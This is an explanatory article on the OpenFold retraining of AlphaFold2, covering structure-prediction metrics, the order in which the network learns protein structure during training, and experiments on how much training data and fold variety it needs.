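# What OpenFold showed about how AlphaFold2 learns and generalizes, and Mohammed AlQuraishi's views on physics and memorization

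## What OpenFold rebuilt and how its predictions are scored

OpenFold is an open-source copy of AlphaFold2, the neural network that Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. DeepMind published AlphaFold2 in 2021 with code to run it, but did not release what researchers would need to retrain it. Gustaf Ahdritz, Nazim Bouatta, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University and their collaborators wrote the missing parts, trained the network from scratch, and then retrained it many times under different conditions. Those runs let people outside DeepMind observe how the network learns. They also bear on a dispute about whether such a network has learned some of the physics of folding or has mostly memorized structures from its training data.

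### Chains, folds and alignments

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 types. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. For example, myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, folds around a small pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule. The pocket's shape lets the iron pick up and release oxygen, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but measuring its shape by X-ray crystallography can take months or years. Trying every possible shape on a computer is infeasible. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) repeats an old estimate that a 100-residue chain sampling shapes at random would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years to fold. Most single-domain proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

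Stretches of a protein chain coil into α-helices or lie side by side as the strands of a β-sheet. These local, regular patterns are called secondary structure. Helices and sheets pack together into a compact unit called a domain, and their overall arrangement is the domain's fold. Many proteins have several domains, often with flexible linkers between them.

Modern prediction methods get much of their information from evolution. A program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up below it in a multiple-sequence alignment (MSA). Matching positions share a column, with dashes where a relative lacks a residue. Columns that change together, a pattern called coevolution, are valuable because they can reveal contacts between residues that are far apart along the chain. For example, if relatives with a bulky residue at position 12 nearly always have a small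 one at position 80, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change at one favors a compensating change at the other. Methods can also use a template, which is the known structure of a related protein, taken from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures.

Every two years a blind contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests prediction methods on structures that are not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) in the 2020 round, against 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

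### One protein through AlphaFold2

One of the hard targets in that round was ORF8, a 106-residue protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Its alignment had only a few dozen sequences.

AlphaFold2 turns an input like this into two tables of numbers. The MSA representation has one row per sequence and one column per residue. The pair representation is a grid with a cell for every pair of residues, 106 by 106 for ORF8. Each cell comes to encode the relative position of its two residues. If the search finds templates, information from them also goes into this grid.

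Both tables then pass through the 48 blocks of the Evoformer. In each block, the MSA table updates the grid, so columns that vary together can affect the cell for that pair of residues. The grid in turn biases which parts of the alignment the network compares. The network also updates the grid using triangles of residues. If A is near B and B is near C, A cannot be far from C, so the network revises the cell for A and C using the cells for the other two pairs. These triangle updates make consistency easier to learn, but they don't guarantee that the grid describes a possible structure at this stage.

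Next, the structure module converts the grid into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body that can move and turn independently of its neighbors. All 106 residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module shifts them into place over repeated rounds. The chain can break during this process, which lets every part of the structure improve at the same time. Small additional networks set the side-chain angles and estimate the accuracy at each residue. The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, which DeepMind calls recycling.

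Jumper and colleagues wanted to see what happens between input and output, so they trained a separate structure module to produce a structure after each block of the network. With recycling, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. The network needed nearly its full depth for ORF8, rearranging the protein's helices and strands over many layers before they settled. For LmrP, a larger protein with two domains, it found the right structure within the first few layers. Each trajectory shows a trained network making a single prediction, but not how training produced that ability.

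### Why the network had to be trained again

DeepMind released AlphaFold2's weights (the roughly 93 million numbers set during training) and the code that uses them, but not the training code or the alignments. The weights describe the network only as it was when training ended. Researchers need snapshots saved during training to find out which abilities the network learned first, and they have to retrain it without a certain kind of protein to find out whether it depends on having seen that kind.

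The alignments were a large part of the obstacle. One sensitive search can take several hours, and *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing time for its replacement collection at more than four million hours. Many groups settled for adjusting DeepMind's weights.

AlQuraishi had worried about this sort of dependence for some time. After the first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, he wrote that its success "presents a serious indictment of academic science", which had far more people working on the problem. In 2021 he founded the OpenFold project with Ahdritz and Bouatta, of Harvard Medical School. They released the first weights and about 400,000 alignments in June 2022. That month OpenFold also announced itself as a non-profit consortium, with AlQuraishi's laboratory and four companies as founding members. A preprint followed in November 2022, and the journal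 version, *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature Methods* in May 2024 with AlQuraishi as senior author.

OpenFold reproduces AlphaFold2's architecture so closely that each program can run with the other's trained weights. For most modules, the developers' tests run the two programs side by side and aim for outputs that differ by no more than 0.0001 at any point. Checking whether training also works the same way requires a measure of accuracy.

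### Two scores that can disagree

The OpenFold experiments mainly use two scores. Both compare the position of each residue's central carbon atom, Cα, in the predicted and experimental structures.

The first is lDDT-Cα, a version of a score that Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, set out in full. Take every pair of Cα atoms that lie within 15 Å of each other in the true structure, and measure the same distances in the prediction. Let $f_t$ be the fraction of those distances that are right to within $t$ ångströms. Then

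$$\text{lDDT-C}\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(f_{0.5} + f_{1} + f_{2} + f_{4}),$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Nobody has to lay one structure over the other.

GDT-TS does need that step. Let $g_t$ be the largest fraction of Cα atoms that any single rigid placement of the prediction over the true structure can bring within $t$ ångströms of their correct positions. Then

$$\text{GDT-TS} = 100 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,(g_{1} + g_{2} + g_{4} + g_{8}).$$

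A prediction for a 200-residue protein with two equal domains might get each domain exactly right but rotate the second by 90 degrees relative to the first. No single alignment then fits both domains. Aligning the first domain puts 100 of the 200 atoms within every threshold. If the rotation moves every atom in the second domain more than 8 Å from its correct position, the other 100 miss every threshold, and GDT-TS is 50.

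For lDDT-Cα, suppose each of the two domains contains 2,000 pairs of atoms within 15 Å of each other, and another 200 such pairs have one atom in each domain. If all 4,000 distances within the domains are correct and all 200 between them are wrong, the score is still 4,000/4,200, or about 0.95, even though the same prediction scores poorly on the other scale.

Mariani and colleagues show this in a real prediction, a model of the two-domain CASP target T0542 in which each domain is accurate but the angle between them is wrong. Local lDDT values are low at the interface between the domains and in a few segments that actually differ from the reference structure.

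Which score is fairer depends on the linker between the domains. If it is floppy, GDT-TS lowers a prediction's score for missing an angle that the protein doesn't hold. If it holds the domains at a fixed angle, getting that angle wrong is a real error, but it barely lowers lDDT-Cα. CASP avoids this problem by splitting targets into domains before scoring, though assessors choose the splits by eye and can disagree.

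As a rule of thumb, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi say that a GDT-TS of 70 means the overall topology is right, 90 means atomic details are right too, and anything above 95 is within experimental accuracy. AlphaFold2 scored 87 on ORF8. The lDDT scale has no such clear thresholds, but in practice even wrong models score well above zero. Mariani and colleagues built models with entirely the wrong fold and found a median all-atom lDDT of 0.20, because any plausible protein structure has some short distances right.

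AlphaFold2 also outputs pLDDT, an estimate of lDDT-Cα at each residue. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's average pLDDT and its true lDDT-Cα across 10,795 chains newer than the training data. Low pLDDT values often mark stretches with no fixed shape. The OpenFold team identified secondary structure with DSSP, a standard program that sorts residues into eight states based on hydrogen bonds inferred from atom positions. DSSP can miss a strand that is in roughly the right place because its atoms are slightly off.

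### The main training run

OpenFold was trained on about 132,000 unique protein chains from the PDB, which have experimental structures, and on a self-distillation set. In self-distillation, a trained network predicts structures for proteins that have no experimental one, and those predictions serve as training targets. To build this set, the team started from some 16 million alignments and repeatedly removed the ones that overlapped most with others. It also removed proteins shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 residues, and alignments with fewer than 200 sequences, which left 270,262. DeepMind's set had 355,993, and Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that an ambiguous description of the filtering explains the difference.

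Training ran in three phases:

| Phase | Protein samples | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 10 million | Fragments of 256 residues |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 million | Fragments of 384 residues, deeper alignments, a penalty for atoms that clash |
| Final phase | 0.5 million | An added output that estimates global accuracy |

The team trained OpenFold on a cluster of 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each processing one protein at a time. They combined the gradients from three rounds before each weight update, so each training step used 132 proteins, close to DeepMind's 128. At that batch size, the first phase works out to roughly 76,000 steps. The whole run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or nearly seven weeks on that cluster, but the model reached most of its final accuracy in the first few percent of that time.

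### How close the copy came

Ahdritz and colleagues report a mean lDDT-Cα of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold2 on nearly 200 recent structures from CAMEO, a service that continually tests prediction methods on new PDB entries. The comparison is slightly biased toward OpenFold because the team chose some of its final model snapshots from when the score on those same proteins peaked.

CASP15, the 2022 round, is a cleaner test. The team ran both models on 90 domains after the fact, since OpenFold was still training for much of the contest:

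| Model | Mean GDT-TS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | 73.8 | 68.6–78.8 |
| AlphaFold2 | 74.6 | 69.7–79.2 |

Alone, intervals that wide would allow for a real gap of a few points. The target-by-target comparison is more reassuring, because OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the domains. However, the two models did not use quite the same data. OpenFold's PDB examples ran to December 2021 and AlphaFold2's only to April 2018, and OpenFold's alignments used newer sequence databases where available.

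A more serious reservation is that OpenFold was not fully independent of AlphaFold2. DeepMind had first trained a preliminary network on the PDB and used it to predict the structures for self-distillation. The OpenFold team could not afford this extra run, so it generated its structures with AlphaFold2's published weights. Such structures supply about three quarters of the training samples in DeepMind's recipe, which OpenFold followed. Although OpenFold was trained from scratch, much of its training data was therefore AlphaFold2's own output, which may explain some of the agreement between the two models.

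Most of OpenFold's accuracy probably doesn't come from training on AlphaFold2's predictions. Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 models on PDB structures alone, for 10,000 steps each, and these averaged 0.866 lDDT-Cα on CAMEO proteins, against 0.907 for the full model on the same set. The experiments with reduced training data also left out the self-distillation set of AlphaFold2 predictions.

Throughout the first phase, a bug in the data-loading code discarded every template belonging to a self-distillation example, so the network received templates only with PDB chains, which made up about a quarter of its samples. The team fixed the code for the later phases and ran those slightly longer to compensate. Overall accuracy did not visibly suffer, but the released model handles templates worse than AlphaFold2 does, and there is evidence that it ignores a template's amino acid sequence. Models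 trained in shorter runs with the corrected code used templates as AlphaFold2 does, which suggests that the bug caused the problem rather than the architecture. The defect matters most for tests of whether the network has learned an energy function, because those tests give it candidate structures as templates.

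## The order in which the model learns to fold proteins

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours of training and about 95% after 2,500, out of roughly 50,000 in total. On the team's cluster, 1,500 GPU-hours is about a day and a half. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the network on the same CAMEO proteins throughout training, so they could see what it learned to predict correctly first.

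### A fast rise and a long tail

In a typical run, lDDT-Cα climbs to about 0.83 within a few thousand steps and improves only slowly after that. The last 95% of the computing time adds about 5% to the average score, but the average doesn't reflect everything the network learns in that time. Networks whose training stops early don't learn the less common kinds of secondary structure. They are also poor at ranking candidate structures for a protein, an ability that develops slowly.

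Later training also makes predictions more chemically plausible. The structure module can leave breaks in the chain and overlapping atoms, and the fine-tuning phase penalizes these violations. Fine-tuning resolved violations soon after it began but had only a modest effect on accuracy, even for proteins of more than 500 residues, where one might expect its longer training fragments to help. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a much shorter fine-tuning phase would do almost as well.

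Even a fully trained network can predict structures with small physical violations. Jumper and colleagues remove these with Amber, a conventional model of the forces between atoms, and find that doing so improves neither GDT nor lDDT-Cα. A prediction can therefore score well even if some of its bonds are physically impossible.

### From a line to a solid shape

Jänes and Beltrao (2024), in *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, write that separate training runs tended to follow the same progression. The network first learns a one-dimensional version of the structure, then a two-dimensional one, and then a three-dimensional one with a reasonably accurate backbone.

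The OpenFold team measured this with principal component analysis. For any set of atoms, the method finds the direction in which they are most spread out, then the widest direction at right angles to it, then the remaining one. Keeping only the positions along the first direction gives something like the structure's shadow on a line, and keeping two gives its shadow on a flat surface. The team compared such shadows with the structures the network predicted at step 5,000. The predictions filled out one direction after another rather than all at once, and the early ones crudely resembled shadows of the later ones.

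Ahdritz and colleagues also checked the size of the predictions using the radius of gyration, which is the root-mean-square distance of a structure's atoms from their center. This radius grows in proportion to the number of residues $N$ in a straight rod, to $N^{1/2}$ in a flat disc, and to $N^{1/3}$ in a solid ball, so plotting it against chain length roughly indicates the shape of the predictions. The team made these plots at four points in training and compared them with experimental structures. Each stage changes gradually into the next, and the team matches the stages to training steps only loosely.

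### Short stretches before whole proteins

To test whether the network learns small pieces before large ones, the team cut the validation proteins into non-overlapping fragments of 10, 20 and 50 residues and scored each fragment separately. During the first 300 to 400 training steps, GDT-TS for whole proteins barely changed, while the fragments' scores improved markedly and the shortest fragments improved most.

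At step 1,000 the network reached a temporary plateau, with ten-residue fragments scoring above 50 and whole proteins below 10. From about step 1,800 scores for every length rose quickly, and whole proteins began to catch up. By step 3,000 the fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70, and by the end of training the gap had shrunk to about ten points. The step counts depend partly on the training settings. The team raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gradually from zero over the first 1,000 steps, so the network changed slowly at the start.

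Part of the early gap between the fragment and whole-protein scores comes from how GDT-TS is calculated. A ten-residue helix is so compact that every Cα atom lies within about 7 Å of its middle. A useless prediction that placed all ten atoms at one point would put them all within the 8 Å threshold and score about 45. For a whole protein, the same prediction would score only a few points. A fragment score just above 50 can therefore reflect quite crude local structure. The improvement in the fragment scores is better evidence than their level, because it continued over hundreds of steps while the whole-protein score stayed nearly flat.

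DeepMind saw a similar order in AlphaFold3, a newer model that predicts proteins together with the molecules bound to them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that scores within single chains reached 97% of their maximum in the first 20,000 training steps. Scores for the interfaces between proteins took more than 60,000 steps to reach 97% of theirs. The network again learned the parts before their arrangement, though the parallel is loose because the smaller unit here is a whole chain.

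### Why helices seem to arrive late

Helices are local structures, so one might expect them to appear early as well. The team's measurements put them late. At each training step they ran DSSP on the predictions and compared its labels with those for the experimental structures. They summarized the agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision (how many predicted labels are right) and recall (how many true labels the prediction recovers):

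$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a model produces 100 strand residues, 80 of them correct, and the real structures contain 160, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

By this measure the network learned α-helices first, then β-sheets, then the rarer types. The order roughly follows how common each type is, except for uncommon variants of the helix. The F1 score for β-sheets leveled off hundreds of steps after GDT-TS for whole proteins did. In the team's animations of training, proper helices and strands appear only once a protein's overall shape is nearly final.

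This is compatible with the fragment results because the two tests require different levels of precision. Suppose every Cα atom in a prediction is 1.9 Å from its correct position. GDT-TS is then at least 75, because every atom meets the 2, 4 and 8 Å thresholds. But the hydrogen bonds that DSSP detects are only about 3 Å long, so 1.9 Å errors can break many of them and leave a roughly correct strand uncounted.

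The network probably learns the rough shape of short stretches first, then the overall arrangement, and then the fine positioning that DSSP requires. Ahdritz and colleagues raise the point about DSSP as a possibility and did not test it directly. The fragment scores fit it, since even ten-residue pieces were far from accurate at step 1,000.

The team also checked whether helices grow piece by piece. For each real helix, they measured the longest unbroken stretch that DSSP identified as helix in the prediction. Very few helices were ever partly recovered. Most went from absent to complete, and this jump coincided with most of the early improvement in the helix F1 score. DSSP is a strict test, which can make gradual improvement look sudden, so the atoms may have moved into place more smoothly. But strictness alone doesn't explain why a whole helix passes at once, which suggests that its residues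 become accurate together.

The network at first predicted short helices and narrow sheets better than long helices and wide sheets, but by the end of training, length and width made almost no difference. The team measured this by scoring predicted contacts, meaning pairs of residues within 8 Å of each other, in helices of different lengths and sheets with different numbers of strands.

### Confidence during training

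pLDDT, the network's estimate of its own accuracy, correlated well with true lDDT-Cα surprisingly early in training, while most predictions were still poor. However, the estimates were too high at first, then too low, and then gradually approached the true values. Ahdritz and colleagues' plot of these changes covers only about the first 5,400 steps.

Estimates can be useful for ranking even when they are all wrong. If three proteins have true scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and the network estimates 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it ranks them perfectly but is overconfident about each one. The later underconfidence may be a lag, since the part of the network that produces pLDDT learns from earlier predictions. When accuracy rises quickly, its estimates could still reflect how bad those predictions were.

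### Runs that stalled

Not every run followed the usual curve. Some improved briefly, got worse, and then converged normally. Others stalled with lDDT-Cα between 0.30 and 0.35. Outside developers saw the same plateau, seemingly at the same level across software versions, modified architectures and computing environments. If developers let a stalled run continue well past 10,000 steps, its score eventually jumped above 0.8 and then improved much like that of any other run.

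The team found a remedy in the main structural loss, the error that training tries to reduce. This loss is called frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. It lays each predicted residue in turn over the corresponding true one and measures how far all the atoms are from their correct positions. Let $d_{ki}$ be the error for atom $i$ when residue $k$ is aligned. Leaving out scaling constants, the clamped loss is the average of

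$$\min(d_{ki}, c),$$

where $c$ is a fixed cap. If $c$ is 10 Å, an atom that is 30 Å away contributes the same loss as one that is 20 Å away. Moving it a little closer changes nothing, so it gives the network no gradient to learn from. Early in training, many atoms are that far off.

The original recipe clamps either every protein in a batch or none of them, with a 90% chance of clamping, so the network can easily go many steps in a row with little useful signal. The revised recipe makes the choice separately for each protein. The overall share of clamped proteins stays the same, but a batch of 132 now contains about 13 unclamped proteins, and the chance of a batch having no unclamped proteins is about one in a million.

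Ahdritz and colleagues compared five runs under the old protocol with 15 under the new one. All 15 new runs converged quickly, but only two of the old runs did. Two others converged late and one did not converge. If the change had made no difference, the chance that all three late or failed runs would be in the old group would be less than 1%. The new protocol also sped up convergence by about 30%, and a model trained to completion with it reached an lDDT-Cα of 0.902, almost the same as before.

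The team still doesn't know the underlying cause. The success of the fix suggests that runs stall for lack of gradient, but an error elsewhere in OpenFold's code could be making the problem worse than it is in AlphaFold2. Outsiders can't check this because DeepMind hasn't released its training code. The main OpenFold run used the old protocol and converged at the normal rate, though Ahdritz and colleagues say it is unclear how a hidden problem of this kind might have affected it.

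Clamping may also help explain why the network learns short stretches first. Residues close together along the chain can't be very far apart in space, so errors in their relative positions are more likely to stay under the cap and keep supplying a gradient. Clamping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AlphaFold3 learned in a similar order even though it was trained differently, to remove random noise from atom positions.

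### Why this is not how a protein folds

These stages show how the network's predictions change during training, not how a protein folds. Folding happens to one molecule under physical forces, while training changes weights that the network uses for every protein. At step 1,000 the network produces a finished prediction for each protein, and most of those predictions are bad. Some early predictions look like the protein's structure projected onto a line. A real protein never passes through such a stage, because neighboring Cα atoms in the chain stay about 3.8 Å apart and two atoms can't occupy the same place.

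Researchers have also changed their minds about how real proteins fold. *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* describes an early view in which helices and sheets formed first and then assembled. Faster measurements later shifted attention to two-state folding, in which a protein goes from unfolded to folded without a detectable intermediate. *Synthesis runs counter to directional folding of a nascent protein domain* reports that proteins longer than about 100 residues are generally thought to form intermediates. Researchers still debate whether these proteins follow one route or several. The experiments reviewed in *Unified understanding of folding and binding mechanisms* indicate that proteins with several subdomains mostly collapse into a compact state before they form much secondary structure.

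The fragment scores from OpenFold's training resemble the older picture, in which local structure comes first, while the DSSP results resemble collapse followed by secondary structure. Because a single run fits both accounts, depending on the measure, it is poor evidence for either.

A closer comparison uses the intermediate structures that AlphaFold2 produces during a single prediction. For *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane obtained these structures from DeepMind for 170 proteins whose folding behavior was known from experiments. They first tried to use each series of structures to predict whether the protein folds in two states or through intermediates. The accuracy was 0.613, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A simple classifier that used only chain length reached 0.656.

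The intermediates themselves matched experiments poorly. Few experimental 3D structures of folding intermediates exist (*Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*), so Outeiral and colleagues used hydrogen–deuterium exchange, which shows which parts of a chain have already folded. For all but the two smallest of the nine proteins, the overlap between the contacts in AlphaFold2's intermediates and those inferred from experiment was only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

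Folding depends on temperature and acidity, so some mismatches could reflect different conditions. AlphaFold2 also produced only one trajectory per protein, compared with up to 200 for other methods. Even so, the results give little reason to treat its intermediate structures as a folding pathway. The paper's title makes a broader claim than these tests can support, because a network could score finished structures accurately without reproducing how proteins fold into them.

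## How much data and variety the model needs

OpenFold improves quickly early in training, so retraining it took little compute, and Ahdritz and colleagues used this to find out how much training data the network needs. A training set can be reduced by including fewer proteins or fewer kinds of protein. Five thousand chains drawn at random from the PDB cover a wide range of folds, but a set of the same size could also consist entirely of variants of a handful of folds, and a network trained only on those might struggle with an unfamiliar fold.

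### Fewer proteins

The number of examples a model needs matters most for molecules that experimenters have studied less. The PDB contained only 1,664 RNA structures when the team wrote, against about 132,000 unique protein chains. If AlphaFold2 needed all of those chains, a similar network for RNA would be a long way off.

The team drew random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains and trained a new network on each for at least 7,000 steps. They excluded the self-distillation set because AlphaFold2 had learned from the whole PDB, so its predictions could have given the new networks information about proteins left out of the subsets. They also ran versions with and without templates. On average, templates made little difference, even when data was scarce.

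A network trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the total, passed an lDDT-Cα of 0.81 by step 7,000. A network trained on every chain peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Accuracy declined gradually as the subsets got smaller, and the network trained on 1,000 chains still reached 0.64.

Even 1,000 proteins provide a lot of training data. A 250-residue chain has about 31,000 pairs of residues, so 1,000 such chains supply about 31 million distances to learn from, though the distances within one protein are far from independent. Training also reuses each chain many times, cropped in different places. At 132 proteins per step, 7,000 steps provide more than 900 samples per chain in the smallest subset.

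These scores are from early training only. The finished OpenFold model reached 0.911, and the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on 10,000 chains would eventually match that or start to overfit. Small differences between subsets may be due to chance, since three repeats of the 10,000-chain run converged at quite different speeds. The team also ran these experiments before it changed how it clamps the structural loss.

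Small training sets have since become a practical tool. *AgentFold* (2026) describes an automated search for better folding networks that trains candidates on 1,000 PDB chains and scores them on CAMEO proteins. The selection of chains takes account of sequence clusters and favors medium lengths, so they aren't a random sample. Training on them only has to show which designs are better, which is a weaker requirement than accurate prediction.

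### The 100-fold claim

The first AlphaFold had a median lDDT-Cα of 0.62 at CASP13 in 2018, slightly below the 0.64 that OpenFold reached with 1,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the first AlphaFold was trained on over 100,000 protein chains, so they conclude that AlphaFold2's architecture is 100 times more data-efficient.

The original paper, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (2020), gives a much lower number. Senior, Evans and colleagues took one representative from each group of domains with similar sequences, which gave 31,247 domains. They set aside 1,820 for testing and trained on the other 29,427. By simple count, OpenFold's smallest subset is about 29 times smaller than that training set, not 100 times.

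Even 29 is a rough figure, because it comes from comparing domains with whole chains. A chain can contain several domains, so 1,000 chains may hold well over 1,000 domains. But Senior and colleagues had removed close relatives from their data, while a random sample of chains can include near-duplicates that add little.

The two accuracy scores also come from different tests. OpenFold's 0.64 is for CAMEO proteins, while Senior and colleagues' 0.62 is for CASP13 domains. For 43 of the 104 CASP13 domains, the assessors found no known structure that would clearly serve as a model. Senior and colleagues report that their network did better on their own test proteins than on the CASP13 domains, so it might well have scored above 0.62 on an easier set. Even a modest difference in difficulty could account for OpenFold's lead of 0.02.

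OpenFold could also use newer sequence databases than the older network, whose alignments came from databases dated October and December 2017. Some of the improvement may therefore come from additional protein sequences rather than from the architecture.

AlphaFold2 very probably needs far fewer structures than its predecessor, since the gap is roughly 30-fold and would probably still be large after these corrections. Measuring the difference would require training both architectures on the same chains and alignments and testing them on the same proteins.

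### Fewer kinds of protein

To remove whole kinds of protein, the team used CATH, a database that sorts protein domains at four levels. Class is the mix of helices and sheets. Architecture is how they are arranged in space, and topology adds the order in which the chain connects them. Homologous superfamily groups domains that probably share an ancestor. A typical antibody domain, for example, is in the mainly β class. Its architecture is a sandwich of two sheets, its topology is immunoglobulin-like, and its superfamily is the immunoglobulins. Domains that match in class, architecture and topology have the same fold, according to *String kernels for protein sequence comparisons*.

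After dropping domains that CATH had not classified, the team had about 440,000 domains, covering 1,385 topologies, 42 architectures and four classes. They picked 100 topologies at random, removed every chain containing one of them from the training data, and kept one chain per topology for testing. They trained networks on all of the remaining topologies, half of them, 10%, and 5%, or about 64 topologies. They also held out five architectures, with 20 test chains from each, and trained networks on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest, down to a single architecture. They trained each network for about 7,000 steps without templates, because templates could have revealed the missing folds.

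Because each experiment had its own test proteins, the team also scored every network on the usual CAMEO set:

| Share of remaining categories used in training | Topologies: lDDT-Cα | Architectures: lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

Removing half of the topologies lowered the score by only 0.02, but cutting them to 10% lowered it by nearly 0.13. The smaller training sets also contained fewer chains, so the table alone doesn't show whether the drop came from less variety or less data. Variety evidently matters beyond the number of chains, because networks trained on smaller random subsets did better. The network trained on the 10% set, which had about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. The network trained on the 5% set, which had 2,000 chains, scored 0.567 on CAMEO, compared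 with 0.64 for one trained on 1,000 random chains.

The size of this effect depends partly on which folds the draw kept, because some folds are much more common than others. *String kernels for protein sequence comparisons* counts 1,363 folds in a set of 10,619 dissimilar domains, and 734 of those folds have only one member. The most common folds also appear most often among test proteins. A random 5% of topologies can easily miss several of them, while a random sample of chains is unlikely to.

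The table measures general accuracy, because CAMEO proteins include folds that the networks saw in training. The held-out test proteins are more informative about performance on unfamiliar folds. The network trained on 5% of topologies scored close to 0.6 on topologies it had never seen, and the one trained on a single architecture peaked at about the same level on unseen architectures. Those scores are near the same networks' CAMEO scores. The sets may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that accuracy drops sharply when the fold is new.

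### Training almost without helices or sheets

The most drastic experiment removed nearly all examples of one type of secondary structure from each network's training data. One network trained exclusively on mainly α domains (15,400 chains) and another exclusively on mainly β domains (21,100 chains). The test domains came from neither class, so most combined helices and sheets. Both networks scored above 0.7 on them.

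Two proteins show what such a score can look like. Lsi1, a channel that carries silicon into rice plants, is almost all helix. TMED1, a human protein involved in moving other proteins around the cell, has a domain made mostly of β-sheet. The network trained on helices predicted Lsi1 well, with an lDDT-Cα of 0.88. Ahdritz and colleagues give its score on TMED1 as 0.66, where it failed to form proper sheets and added a small helix that doesn't belong. The network trained on sheets predicted TMED1 reasonably well, but its prediction of Lsi1 had badly aligned helices and a spurious sheet.

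Both networks made somewhat sensible predictions for the type of structure unfamiliar to them. Where the real structure has a sheet, the helix-trained network traced roughly the right path but placed the atoms too imprecisely for DSSP to recognize strands.

The team also measured how much secondary structure each network recovered on CAMEO proteins:

| Training class | lDDT-Cα | Helix recall | Helix F1 | Strand recall | Strand F1 |
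|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly α | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.766 |
| Mainly β | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0.856 |

The network trained on hardly any sheets still found 74% of strand residues, and the one trained on hardly any helices found 84% of helix residues. The second network even has the higher F1 for helices. The first finds more of the real helices but seems to predict too many. Its recall and F1 imply that about 72% of the residues it predicts to be helical actually are, compared with about 81% for the second. The stray helix in TMED1 is an example of this kind of overprediction.

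Small differences in these figures may not be reliable. For coil, the irregular parts of a chain, the same table in the paper gives the helix-trained network a recall of 0.507 and an F1 of 0.801. Those can't both be right if they cover the same residues, because with a recall of 0.507, F1 can be at most 0.67, even with perfect precision.

Helices may also be easier to learn from few examples. Each hydrogen bond in an α-helix joins residues four apart along the chain, so one short helix shows the whole pattern. A β-strand bonds to another strand that may be a hundred residues away, and the two can run in the same direction or in opposite directions.

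### What the hold-outs left in

Removing a class or fold from the training set doesn't remove every example of its secondary structure. The team counted helices and strands in 1,000 random samples from each training set and confirmed that mainly α domains contain some strands and mainly β domains contain some helices. The networks therefore still saw some examples of the element that was supposed to be missing, though relatively few. In a set of 21,100 chains, even a small proportion of helices is a large number.

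Small pieces of structure, such as two helices joined by a tight turn or two neighboring strands joined by a hairpin, also recur across many folds. A network trained without a particular fold has therefore probably still been trained on most of that fold's parts.

A bigger caveat is that each network still received an MSA for the protein at test time. A network that has learned from other proteins how to interpret coevolution can use it to infer contacts in a fold it has never seen. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that AlphaFold2 learns to relate alignments to structures and that earlier methods could extract structural information from alignments without training on any structures. So 1,000 chains may be enough for proteins partly because the alignments provide additional structural information. RNA also shows coevolution, which is encouraging for the original question.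 The team says the approach is still unproven for molecules without coevolution.

lDDT-Cα also makes the losses look milder than they are, because it barely registers errors in overall arrangement. The team therefore scored fragments of different lengths for the topology and architecture experiments, and found that reduced variety damaged global structure disproportionately. A network with too few folds to learn from can still build plausible local pieces, but it has more trouble putting them together. So a score near 0.6 doesn't guarantee a usable model of the whole protein.

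### Local patterns rather than whole folds

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network does not depend strongly on the variety of whole folds in its training data. They think it learns mainly from local patterns, such as how a fragment, a helix or a single residue relates to the alignment, rather than from the global shapes that CATH describes. This fits the order in which the network learns, with predictions improving for short stretches before whole proteins.

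The first AlphaFold offers some independent support. To save memory and limit overfitting, Senior and colleagues trained it only on the distances between one stretch of 64 residues and another, so no training example covered the whole fold of a longer protein. It still produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest CASP13 domains, and the paper reports success on previously unknown folds. A network can evidently predict many structures well by combining many local relationships from an alignment.

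"Somewhat indifferent" is a little strong, though, because accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.567 as topologies became scarce. Local patterns can explain this drop too, since a set of 64 topologies contains fewer local arrangements as well as fewer folds. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses, which would require removing folds while keeping the range of local fragments constant.

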